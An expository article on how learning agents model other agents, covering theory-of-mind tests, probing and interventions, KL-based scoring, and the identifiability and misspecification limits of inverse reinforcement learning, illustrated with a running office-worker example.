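# How Learning Agents Model the Behaviour of Other Agents over Training

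## What it means for a learner to model another agent

Agent modelling is the study of how one decision-maker forms expectations about what another will do next, what it wants and what it knows. Psychologists call the human ability to form such expectations theory of mind. Artificial versions go back to the game theory of the early 1950s, and are now needed by systems such as poker programs, tutoring software, driverless cars and language models that talk to people. A learning system can arrive at accurate expectations in more than one way, and the difference may not show until circumstances change.

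Suppose two programs forecast where an office worker, Mira, goes at ten each morning. For six months she walks to the second-floor kitchen on nineteen days out of twenty, and both programs forecast this pattern exactly. One program has counted her trips, while the other has inferred that she wants coffee and believes the coffee machine is on the second floor. Then the office manager moves the machine to the fourth floor, and Mira reads the email announcing the move. The program that counted trips still forecasts the second floor, while the other correctly forecasts the fourth. Their forecasts over the six months were identical, so studying them could not have shown which program would be right after the move.

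The *learner* is the system whose expectations are being examined, here either program. The *target agent*, or target, is the agent or person it learns about, here Mira. When the two act together, the target is also called a *partner*. A *policy* is the rule that gives an agent's probability of each action in each situation. *Fitting*, as the trip-counter does, means reproducing the target's observed behaviour through regularities that fail when the situation changes. A *model of another agent*, which the other program has, is information inside the learner about the target's goals, beliefs, abilities or policy that the learner uses and that carries over to new situations.

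### What a model can be about

The research literature often uses "model" more loosely. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) define a model as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about some property of the other agent. The trip-counter satisfies that definition. Their survey shows that researchers have tried to predict many different properties.

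The simplest thing a learner can model about another agent is its next action, such as that Mira will go to the second floor. A goal is the outcome she is trying to bring about (coffee), and a belief is whatever she takes to be true, correctly or not (the machine is on the second floor). An ability is something she can do, such as open the fourth-floor door with her key card. Her policy is what she would do in every situation, including ones that have never come up. A forecast of her next action covers only one situation, but a learner that models her goal, beliefs and abilities together can work out what she would do in many, so it can make sensible predictions about a morning unlike any it has seen.

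The oldest artificial method, fictitious play, dates from 1951 and uses only actions. Each player treats the other's strategy as the frequency distribution of its past moves. Keeping separate frequencies for separate circumstances improves on this, but the number of distributions grows quickly. If behaviour may depend on the last *n* observations and each can take *m* values, the learner needs up to *m*ⁿ distributions. Ten observations with four values each give more than a million, and the learner will never see an example of most of them. Albrecht and Stone also point out that observed actions are hard to generalise when the learner does not know the target's preferences, a problem that more data of the same kind may not solve. One remedy is to assume that the target is maximising some unknown quantity, estimate that quantity from its behaviour, and work out what would maximise it in a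 new situation.

This remedy relies on an assumption to generalise, and the assumption can be wrong. Mira sometimes presses the wrong lift button and ends up on the third floor. Random slips like this, which make an agent's action differ from the one it intended, are called *execution noise*. A learner that assumes she never slips will conclude that she wanted something on the third floor. A systematic error like this in the learner's assumptions about how the target chooses is called *misspecification*.

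### Predicting, representing and using

Three separate questions each need their own evidence: whether a learner predicts the other agent's behaviour, whether it represents anything about that agent internally, and whether it uses what it represents.

Prediction is the easiest to test because it requires only the learner's forecasts and the target's actions. Researchers often report it as a *learning curve*, which plots a score against the amount of training or the number of observations. For example, a curve might show the share of Mira's trips a program predicts correctly after 10, 50 and 100 days. The curve can rise on familiar targets because the learner has memorised their habits, so a stricter test uses *held-out agents*, targets or partners that the learner never encountered in training.

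The best-known test of prediction is the *false belief test* from developmental psychology, in which the learner must predict where someone will look for an object moved without their knowledge. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) describes the standard version. Sally believes her marble is in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The right answer is the basket, so a learner that just reports where the marble is will get this wrong. In the *true belief control*, the story is the same except that Sally sees the move, so the right answer is the box.

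The true belief control matters because a crude trick is enough to pass the false belief test. *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning* describes a video task in which a woman points at one of two boxes. Someone who always picked the other box would do well on the eight false belief trials without considering her beliefs, but would fail the four true belief trials. Child psychologists have disagreed for years about a subtler shortcut, the "perceptual access" rule, which assumes that people who see something know about it and act correctly, while people who don't see it don't know and act incorrectly. In a false belief story with two locations, acting incorrectly means choosing the object's first location, so the rule gives the right answer. In many true belief stories, though, the character watches the move, goes out and comes back. The object is out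 of sight when she returns, so the rule wrongly predicts that she will act incorrectly.

Children show this pattern. From about age 4 they pass the false belief test but begin to fail the control, which they pass again only at around 8 to 10. In *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025) compared the shortcut explanation with a rival one, that the control question is so trivial that children suspect a catch. They tested 165 children aged 4 to 7 on modified versions of the tasks. The failures disappeared, even in conditions where the perceptual access rule predicts they should persist. This favours the rival explanation for children. Failing the control therefore does not prove that a learner relies on a shortcut, since an odd question can produce the same failure.

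The usual tool for the second question, what a learner represents, is the *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal activations (the numbers its units produce while processing an input). *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced it. For a yes-or-no property, the probe computes σ(**w**·**h** + *b*), where **h** is the list of activations, **w** and *b* are numbers fitted on labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. For example, one could record a network's activations while it follows Mira's mornings and train a probe to predict from them whether she has seen the email.

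A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists the method's correlational nature among its standing criticisms, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also distinguishes decodable information from information on which a decision depends.

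Evidence of use requires a *causal intervention*, in which the experimenter changes an internal activation and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Sahin and colleagues intervene on attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between positions in a text. They record one head's output while the model reads a story in which the character misses the move, then substitute it for the same head's output in a story where she sees the move. If that head carries the information that the character's belief no longer matches the world, the model's preference should shift towards the old location.

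Probes and interventions can give conflicting results. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examines models trained on both images and text. In one of them, BAGEL, a probe reached at least 99.9% accuracy, but editing the activations at the same place, along one direction or several, had no spatially selective effect. In another, Chameleon-7B, the probe was perfect at every layer, and an edit along a single direction did work at the layer tested. A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may use the information in a form that the edit did not touch.

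### Learning over training and adapting within an episode

A learner can improve at predicting another agent on two timescales, which people often confuse. During training, an algorithm changes the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Within a single episode, such as one match or one conversation, the weights can stay fixed while the network's behaviour changes, because its input includes more of what the other agent has done.

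Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, show both in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but in a single round each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. An episode lasts 100 rounds. Each learning agent spends half of its training episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent isn't told which kind of opponent it faces, so it has to work this out from play.

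The researchers then tested an agent trained only on the fixed strategies. During an episode, it shifted towards the best response to whichever opponent it had met. Next they froze its weights, which ended its training but still let it adapt within an episode, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit the way the frozen agent adapted. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, call the knowledge held in the weights a "general theory of mind" and the knowledge formed from observations of one agent an "agent-specific theory of mind".

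A learning curve can plot a learner's score against rounds of interaction or against training time. A score that rises from round 1 to round 100 does not show what training contributed. To measure that, researchers give the same test to *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at known points in its training. If an early checkpoint does not improve over 100 rounds and a late one improves a lot, training has taught the learner to adapt.

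### Scoring a prediction

A *comprehension measure* is any score of how well the learner's model matches the target, separate from the reward the learner earns. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of the target's actions that the learner predicts correctly, but it leaves out much of the information about how well the model matches the target.

Take a target that goes left 80% of the time and right 20%. One learner predicts 80/20 and another predicts 60/40. Asked for the likelier action, both say "left" every time, and both are right 80% of the time. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence tells them apart. For a target with true probabilities *P* and a learner with predicted probabilities *Q*, it is

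D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln[P(a)/Q(a)],

summed over the possible actions *a*. The first learner scores 0. The second scores 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), which is 0.230 − 0.139, or about 0.09 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). An overconfident learner does worse than either, at the same accuracy.

| Predicted left/right | Accuracy when naming the likelier action | KL divergence from the target |
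|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 80% | 0 |
| 60/40 | 80% | 0.09 nats |
| 99/1 | 80% | 0.43 nats |

The divergence is the average extra surprise per action from holding the wrong probabilities. Even a small divergence of 0.09 adds up. Over 100 moves, 80 of them to the left, the observed sequence is about 9,400 times as probable under the 80/20 prediction as under the 60/40 prediction. Holding the wrong probabilities can also change a decision. If guarding the right-hand side is worthwhile whenever the chance of a move to the right exceeds 30%, the 60/40 learner will guard it but the 80/20 learner will not.

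The measure has several limitations. It is not symmetric (swapping *P* and *Q* gives 0.10 here), and it becomes infinite if the learner gives zero probability to something the target does. Computing it requires the target's true probabilities, which an experimenter knows for an artificial agent but can only estimate for a person. It is also an average over the situations the experimenter chose, so a trip-counter tested only on ordinary mornings can score close to zero. Finally, it compares only actions. A target that deliberately chooses left 80% of the time and one that always intends left but slips one time in five have the same policy in this situation, so a learner that confuses them scores no worse until something changes the rate of slips.

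A learner's reward also doesn't always reflect how well it understands the other agent. In *Learning Sharing Behaviors with Arbitrary Numbers of Agents* (2018), a learned model of rule-based agents scored above 0.78 on accuracy and below 0.08 on KL divergence, even for agents that behaved partly or wholly at random. A second learner then took the model's predictions as input. Against passive and aggressive opponents, it reached a perfect policy, but more slowly than it did with a baseline description of the game. Against a random opponent, it learned a policy with the predictions but failed with the baseline. Agents can also earn high reward with little understanding of each other, which is a particular concern when they have trained together and grown used to each other's habits. Researchers check for this with *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs to see whether they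 can work together.

### What counts as understanding

Researchers disagree about whether a learner that passes every prediction test understands the agent it is predicting. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement about language models to two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. People observe actions *A* and use some computation *f* to attribute mental states *M*. A model given the same actions uses *f′* to attribute *M′*. Some researchers ask whether the model attributes the same mental states as people do (*M* = *M′*), while others ask whether it uses the same computation (*f* = *f′*). A third and stronger claim is that the shared computation is theory-like, meaning that it uses an account of how mental states cause actions to work backwards from the observed actions to the states that best explain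 them.

Hu and colleagues' main analogy is a lookup table for multiplication, which can return the right product for every pair of numbers anyone has asked about. Whenever it fails, an engineer can add the missing entry, which raises its score without changing its method. They call the equivalent for language models "training away": developers update a model on the test items it failed, and the update looks like progress. They also imagine a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it senses a red dot. The robot passes the mirror test for self-recognition, but this does not show that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

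Hu and colleagues favour the computational view, mainly because nobody can list all the behaviours that theory of mind makes possible. They concede that computation is also hard to measure. Tests altered to expose shortcuts add other demands, so a model may fail because it has not learned what "transparent" means, and people also do worse on some of the altered tests. Looking inside the network does not settle the matter either, because someone must first decide which internal feature would count as a belief.

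Philosophers have long argued for judging a model by its results. Rabinowitz and colleagues, following Daniel Dennett, measure our understanding of other people by how much our models help us predict and plan, regardless of whether those models match the mechanism inside the other person's head. This does not quite contradict Hu and colleagues' position, because they compare a learner with a human observer, while Rabinowitz and colleagues compare a model with the target's own machinery. A learner could share neither the observer's method nor the target's structure and still send Mira to the right floor.

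In practice the two camps want similar experiments. AGENT, one of the benchmarks that Hu and colleagues recommend as computation-focused, may train a learner on scenes where a character saves effort by crossing a bridge, then test it on scenes where the character goes through a hole in a barrier. The test still scores behaviour, but the new scene differs on the surface while the principle stays the same, so a lookup table would have no entry for it. Carry-over to new situations is therefore a reasonable working criterion for whether a learner has a model of another agent at all. Only evidence about the learner's internal workings bears directly on the further question of whether that model resembles a human one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a compatible point that success on behavioural outcomes does not establish robust and general competence, and that different tests may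 be needed to do so.

Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) object in *Mind Your Theory* that both camps skip a step. Before inferring what another agent believes, a learner has to decide whether to model that agent's mind at all, and how deeply. "She thinks the machine is upstairs" is one level, and "she thinks that I think it is upstairs" is a deeper one. Modelling more deeply is not always better, since treating a cooperative partner as a schemer can create false suspicions. Questions in standard belief tests make the required depth obvious, so they test only the inference. A wrong answer alone does not show whether the learner failed to consider the other mind or considered it and reasoned badly.

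*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) offers what it presents as the first rigorous definition of machine theory of mind. The definition has two layers. A process *f* maps an agent, or a class of agents, to a model *m*, which then maps the environment to a set of "insights" about that agent: its intention, its likely next decision and its emotional state. In symbols, *f*: 2^𝒜 → ℳ and *m*: ℰ → 𝒪, where 𝒜 is the set of agents, ℳ the models, ℰ the environments and 𝒪 the insights. Both *f* and *m* depend on time, and *f* updates on a separate timescale from the environment, so the notation can represent a learner that slowly revises how it builds models while responding quickly to what a particular agent is doing.

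The definition comes with eight principles, including that a machine theory of mind should update continually with experience, start by simulating others as if they were like itself when it has no evidence, seek new evidence to resolve ambiguities, and handle nested beliefs. Cuzzolin also requires it to explain behaviour as well as predict it, and expects the benefit to show in rare situations, where past behaviour provides little evidence. The paper does not explain how a theory of mind built from observation could make up for missing observations.

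The definition usefully describes the parts, but it does not distinguish modelling from fitting, because it does not require the insights to be correct or to hold when circumstances change. Mira's trip-counter meets the definition because it maps Mira to a model, and the model returns "second floor" for every environment it receives.

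## What theory says can be inferred from another agent's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what an agent wants from its behaviour, by looking for a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives their two motives: to model how people and animals learn, and to give a machine a reward function that would make it behave successfully. Ng and Russell also argued that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than the policy. For example, "wants coffee" is shorter than Mira's timetable, and it still applies after the office manager moves the coffee machine.

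### The Boltzmann choice model

A learner cannot get from behaviour to rewards without assuming something about how the target chooses. The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, such as Mira's wrong lift button, but makes costly ones rarer. The probability of choosing option *a* is

P(a) = exp(β R(a)) / Σ exp(β R(b)),

where R is the reward and the sum runs over all the options *b*. The number β measures how reliably the target picks what it prefers. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best option. When an action pays off only later, the formula uses the total reward expected from that action onwards, so pressing the lift button scores well because coffee follows.

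With two options the formula reduces to ln[P(A)/P(B)] = β[R(A) − R(B)]. If a target picks A over B 73% of the time, β times the reward gap is about 1, since ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. The gap could then be about 1 with β = 1, or about 0.5 with β = 2. A careless chooser with a strong preference can therefore produce the same data as a careful chooser with a weak one. More observations would make the estimate of the product more precise, but they would not separate β from the reward gap. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about tasks with many steps, where a target with a different β behaves exactly like one with the learner's β and a rescaled reward.

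This is often harmless, because rescaling does not change the order of the target's preferences. But it matters when a learner has to weigh the preference against something else, such as the price of a second coffee machine.

To fit the rewards, a learner guesses them, works out what behaviour they predict, and corrects the guess. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, gives the correction for a reward that is a weighted sum of each action's features. It is the difference between how often a feature occurs in the observed behaviour and how often the current guess predicts it. If Mira visits the kitchen on 19 mornings out of 20 and the guess predicts 15, the learner raises the weight on kitchens. According to the review, a learned reward can also include the effects of factors missing from the model. For example, if a commuter takes the slow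 bus because she has never heard of the train, a model that leaves out what she knows will treat her choice as a preference for buses.

### Ambiguity about a rational target

Behaviour leaves the scale of rewards unknown, and it also cannot reveal rewards that cancel out. Suppose Mira received five points for stepping into the lift and lost them again on stepping out. She would behave as before, so her movements could not show whether these rewards exist. Researchers call this potential-based shaping, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that it yields a family of reward functions that all fit the same expert policy. Extra knowledge can remove the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites one sufficient condition, which is knowing some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state, such as standing still if that always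 gives zero reward.

Behaviour also depends on what the target believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a learner that knows the target's reward. The learner also knows that the target acts optimally and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where the learner has watched it. Even this learner may be unable to predict what the target will do in a different environment. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that blood pressure influences. In ordinary practice, treatment 1 succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Suppose that every patient also takes a drug that fixes blood pressure at a healthy level. Two causal models of the disease fit the earlier data equally well but give different predictions for these patients. In the first,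 treatment 1 would succeed for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 0 would succeed for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. The AI's past choices do not reveal which model it has learned.

The data still limit how well each treatment could work on the drug. In the example, 40% of patients already had healthy blood pressure, so their results under each treatment are on record. Nobody knows how the drug would affect the other 60%. On the drug, treatment 1 must succeed for between 40% and 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for between 20% and 80%. The learner can be sure that the AI will reject a treatment only if that treatment's best case is worse than the other's worst case. Here the ranges overlap, so it can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this test. The ranges are narrower when the new condition was more common in the observed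 data, so a learner can forecast more confidently in situations that resemble some part of what it has seen.

### Separating goals from irrationality

These results assume a target that chooses well, apart from random errors. People also make systematic errors, such as procrastinating, misjudging risks and giving in to temptation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner can infer when it does not know how rational the target is. They describe the target as a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. They assume the learner already knows the target's complete policy and only has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

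A policy never splits uniquely into a planner and a reward function. Every reward function is compatible with the policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. Observing a rational target in enough different environments would resolve the ambiguity over reward shaping, but observation does not resolve this one. The learner also has no safe way to act on the target's behalf, because whatever it does, some compatible reward function makes its regret (the shortfall from the best achievable result) at least half the worst possible.

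Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. They find that three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. In Mira's case, the first is that she wants nothing and her planner simply carries out her routine. The second is that she earns a point whenever she follows her routine, and greedily collects the points. The third is that she loses a point whenever she follows her routine, and greedily picks the worst action available. A programmer could build each of these from her policy with a few extra lines of code. Every correct explanation has to generate the policy too, so none can be much shorter.

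A fourth construction reverses the goal. It puts a minus sign in front of the reward in the sensible explanation, and the planner flips the sign back before it plans. On this account, Mira hates coffee and consistently fails to avoid it. Her behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer, so a preference for simplicity gives almost no reason to choose between a goal and its opposite.

The threat from the three absurd explanations depends on the sensible explanation being more complex than they are, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture. They argue that a full account of human bias needs a lot of numerical detail, that judgements of what counts as irrational vary between cultures and even with the order of questions, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for making the split. These arguments show that the sensible explanation is complicated, but not that it is longer than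 the shortest program for the policy, which must also be complicated because human behaviour is. If brains really do produce behaviour by planning towards goals, the sensible explanation might be that shortest program, though the reversed goal would still be a problem.

All these explanations imply the same actions while the target stays the same, so a learner can predict those actions without choosing between explanations. But the explanations imply different actions if the target's planning changes. If Mira's planning improved, she would get coffee sooner if she wants it, and stop going to the machine if she hates it. A learner therefore has to choose between the explanations to help her, or to forecast what she would do with better advice.

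Examining the target's algorithm as well as its behaviour could settle some cases. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and have calculated that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the four tens. These opposite motives lead to the same action, but in the first case her algorithm estimates her chances from the cards, and in the second from Bob's manner. Reading the algorithm would show which motive she has, as long as its variables mean what their names suggest.

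### Assumptions that restore inference

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and weaknesses. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and suggest looking for a minimal set.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) had already shown that, under a few specific assumptions, a learner can use Bayesian inference to estimate a target's preferences, beliefs, noise and discounting together. The learner assumes Boltzmann choice and allows for false beliefs and one bias, hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* steps away counts for only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value. Someone who discounts like this can prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100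 in 30.

In one of their scenarios, a woman takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way, and goes in. A preference for the café combined with a temptation she did not foresee explains this route well. A steady preference for the café would have taken her to the café, and a steady preference for donuts would have taken her to a nearer donut shop. In another test, the target eats donuts in two episodes and goes to the café in one. A model without the bias infers that the target prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the target prefers the café.

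That is not much better than even. It rises if the learner starts out thinking heavy noise is less likely, so the answer depends on the prior as well as the data. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar routes, and the participants rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanations. This supports the model as an account of how people judge one another, though their shared judgement could be wrong about a given target. A bias the learner knows about can even make behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) shows this with an optimist who risks falling into a hole to reach the larger reward.

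### How much a wrong model of the target matters

Any assumed model of human choice will be somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a small error in that model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. They also prove that this cannot happen under certain conditions.

In their set-up, a list of numbers θ describes the reward. The learner assumes the target follows a policy π̃ that depends on θ, but the target actually follows a different policy π*. The learner picks the value θ̃ that makes the observed actions most probable under π̃. The error in the human model is the KL divergence between the two policies, and the error in the reward is the squared distance between θ̃ and the true value θ*.

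The pessimistic theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model, any dataset and any tolerance, however small, there is a true policy that makes the learner's reward error more than half of the largest possible. This policy is within the tolerance of the assumed one in every state and for every reward, and the observed actions are its most likely choices. To construct it, the proof picks a reward θ* far from the learner's answer, θ̃. It then copies the assumed policy, except that when the reward is θ*, it raises the probability in a tiny interval around each observed action. Shrinking the intervals makes the divergence between the two policies as small as one likes. The observed actions now point to θ*, but the learner still infers θ̃ because its assumed model doesn't include the raised probabilities.

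Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the target's biases would have to affect exactly the actions that happen to be in the dataset. For example, a driver would have to overvalue one precise pedal pressure but not slightly higher or lower ones.

Their optimistic theorem needs two conditions. The true reward must be identifiable, meaning that a single value θ* fits the data best under the true policy. Both policies must also be strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, as θ varies, the log-probability of any action has at most one peak and curves downwards at a rate of at least some constant *c*. Then

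E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)],

where the left side averages over datasets and the right side over the states that the target visits. The bound is linear in the divergence, but it applies to the squared distance, so halving the distance that it allows takes a divergence four times smaller.

The proof uses the curvature of the assumed model's log-likelihood, which falls away from its peak at the learner's answer θ̃ at least as fast as a parabola. If θ̃ were far from θ*, the log-likelihood would therefore be much lower at θ* than at θ̃. But with plenty of data, no model can have a higher average log-likelihood than the process that produced the data, and at θ* the assumed model's average is lower than that process's by exactly the KL divergence. The average log-likelihood can therefore differ between θ̃ and θ* by at most the KL divergence, which limits how far apart they can be. Hong and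 colleagues apply the curvature condition to both policies, although with unlimited data this argument needs it only for the assumed one.

In the earlier example, suppose the target's β is really 2 and its reward gap is 0.5, but the learner assumes that β = 1. From the 73% it infers a gap of 1, a squared error of 0.25. At the true gap, the assumed model predicts 62% instead of 73%, a divergence of about 0.026 nats. If the gap can lie only between 0 and 1, *c* is about 0.197 and the bound is about 0.27, just above the actual error. The bound weakens quickly as the range of possible gaps widens. If the gap may be as large as 5, the multiplier 2/*c* rises from about 10 to about 300, because a target that almost always picks the same option reveals little about how strongly it prefers it.

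The curvature condition can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best choice when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the probability of moving up has two peaks. They also bound the divergence caused by particular biases, such as shortsightedness or false beliefs about how the world responds. These bounds are linear in the size of the bias but can be very loose. For false beliefs, the multiplier includes 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one. They use γ = 0.98 in their grid experiments, which makes this factor alone 2,500.

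The experiments gave better results than such multipliers would suggest. In three grid worlds, a simulated target chose between a distant goal worth 3 points, with lava along the way, and a nearby waypoint worth 1. The researchers made the target underestimate the chance of slipping or give too little weight to future rewards, by varying amounts. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, they gave the target false beliefs about its thrusters or stopped its training early. In every case, a small divergence went with a small reward error.

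For human data, the researchers collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these flights, then moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy. The reward error shrank as they did so. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because every experiment inferred only a single number (the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad), and the researchers improved the model by blending in more and more of the correct answer, which is easier than the methods available in practice.

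*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It analyses the standard assumptions, including Boltzmann choice, and finds that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. The two conclusions are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that the reward is identifiable and that the curvature condition holds. Checking the curvature condition for a real person would require already having a good model of that person. The theorem is therefore a reason to work on better human models, but it can't be used to certify any particular model.

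### Mistakes about the available options

A learner can also be wrong about which options the target considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts, because of their flashy packaging, and buys them. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, larger pack will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

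At worst, the learner infers the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person who dislikes lava must choose between a route that crosses five squares of lava and one that crosses six, and takes the first. The learner wrongly assumes that the only alternatives crossed two squares or none. Of the routes it considers, the chosen one has the most lava, so it infers that the person likes lava.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four grid worlds, with 24 cases of each type. They measured regret as the reward the robot lost by holding the wrong belief about the person's options. In the worst type, the best option was one that only the robot thought was available, and the person had other options that the robot did not know about. Average regret for this type was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list included everything the person could do plus some extras. The median was zero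 for every type, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. A few severe cases, including one with a regret of 24.7, account for the high average.

Some mistakes helped slightly. When the best option was on both lists and the robot's list was longer, average regret was −0.04. Swapping the two lists gave exactly +0.04, and the paper proves that such pairs cancel out when the person would make the same choice from either list. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options. Even so, in a fifth grid world, a robot wrongly assumed that the person had considered routes ending away from the goal, and it reached a badly wrong belief, with a regret of 0.67.

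### Targets that are still learning

The theory so far treats the target's policy as fixed, but people often learn a task while others watch them. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated a target learning to move around a five-by-five grid with two reward squares, each worth a whole number of points from 0 to 4. That gives 25 possible reward functions, so an observer that knows nothing gives the true one a probability of 4%. After watching 181 attempts, an observer that assumed the target was a fixed Boltzmann agent had barely raised this probability. Assuming that a fixed target was learning was about as damaging.

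The target's earliest attempts misled the learner most, and later ones were more useful because the target's behaviour had come closer to what the learner expected. This supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before researchers record them.

Wrong assumptions about the details of how the target learns did much less harm. Giles and Chan varied a parameter λ, from 0 to 1, which controls how far the target relies on the rewards that followed an action rather than on its own running estimates. When the true λ was 0.5, the learner gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed λ from 0 to 0.8.

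A target that is still learning can also reveal more than an expert. If two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random, an expert knows that the choice of button makes no difference, so its choices reveal nothing about which fruit it prefers. A beginner that gets an apple from the first button will tend to press it again if it prefers apples and switch if it prefers bananas, so its reaction reveals its preference. The learner observing the target can use this only if it knows roughly how the target learns, as it did in these simulations.

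Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove guarantees under weaker assumptions. The learner sees the target's actions but not its rewards, and must estimate the reward function after every round. In one setting the target is "no-regret", meaning that its average loss per round, compared with always playing the best action, shrinks towards zero. The learner can then do well by assuming that the target's last action is the best one. If the target's total regret over *T* rounds is at most *f*(*T*), and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner's choices lose at most 1 + *f*(*T*) in total. In a task with several states, the 1 becomes the number of states.

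The learner cannot count on finding out anything more. Suppose the target chooses coffee every time. It has no regret whether coffee is worth 1 and tea 0 or each is worth 0.5, so it behaves identically in both cases for ever. The learner's best compromise is to guess 0.75 for coffee and 0.25 for tea, which is off by about 0.35 in either case, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that every method faces such a case, and that this also holds for an error measure based on the KL divergence between the Boltzmann policies that the true and estimated rewards imply.

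In their other setting, the target makes Boltzmann choices based on its own estimates of the rewards, which converge to the true values. It sometimes picks worse options, and picks the worst ones least often, so its behaviour gives information about the rewards of all the options. The learner estimates these rewards by counting how often the target has chosen each action, taking logarithms and dividing by β. For the target that picks A 73% of the time, with β = 1 and the rewards set to sum to zero, this gives +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, the same gap of 1 as before.

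The learner's error then has two sources, the randomness of the sample and the target's own early mistakes. If the target's accumulated error grows like √*T*, the learner's grows slightly faster, like √(*T* log *T*), so its average error per round goes to zero. The guarantee holds only once the target has tried every action, and it weakens in proportion to how rare the rarest action is. It also requires the learner to know β, since the data still determine only the product. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, a guarantee for the KL measure that would not depend on rare actions.

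Their counting method ignores the order of the target's actions, so it discards the reactions that helped Giles and Chan's learner. It therefore works without knowledge of how the target learns, but it could not infer anything from the two buttons that deliver fruit at random.

### What the proofs leave open about trained networks

The impossibility results apply to all learners, including neural networks. A network that reliably separates people's goals from their biases must get the necessary assumptions from something other than those people's behaviour. The assumptions might come from its architecture, from other agents in its training, or from text in which people explain their actions. The theorems do not establish which of these sources would be enough.

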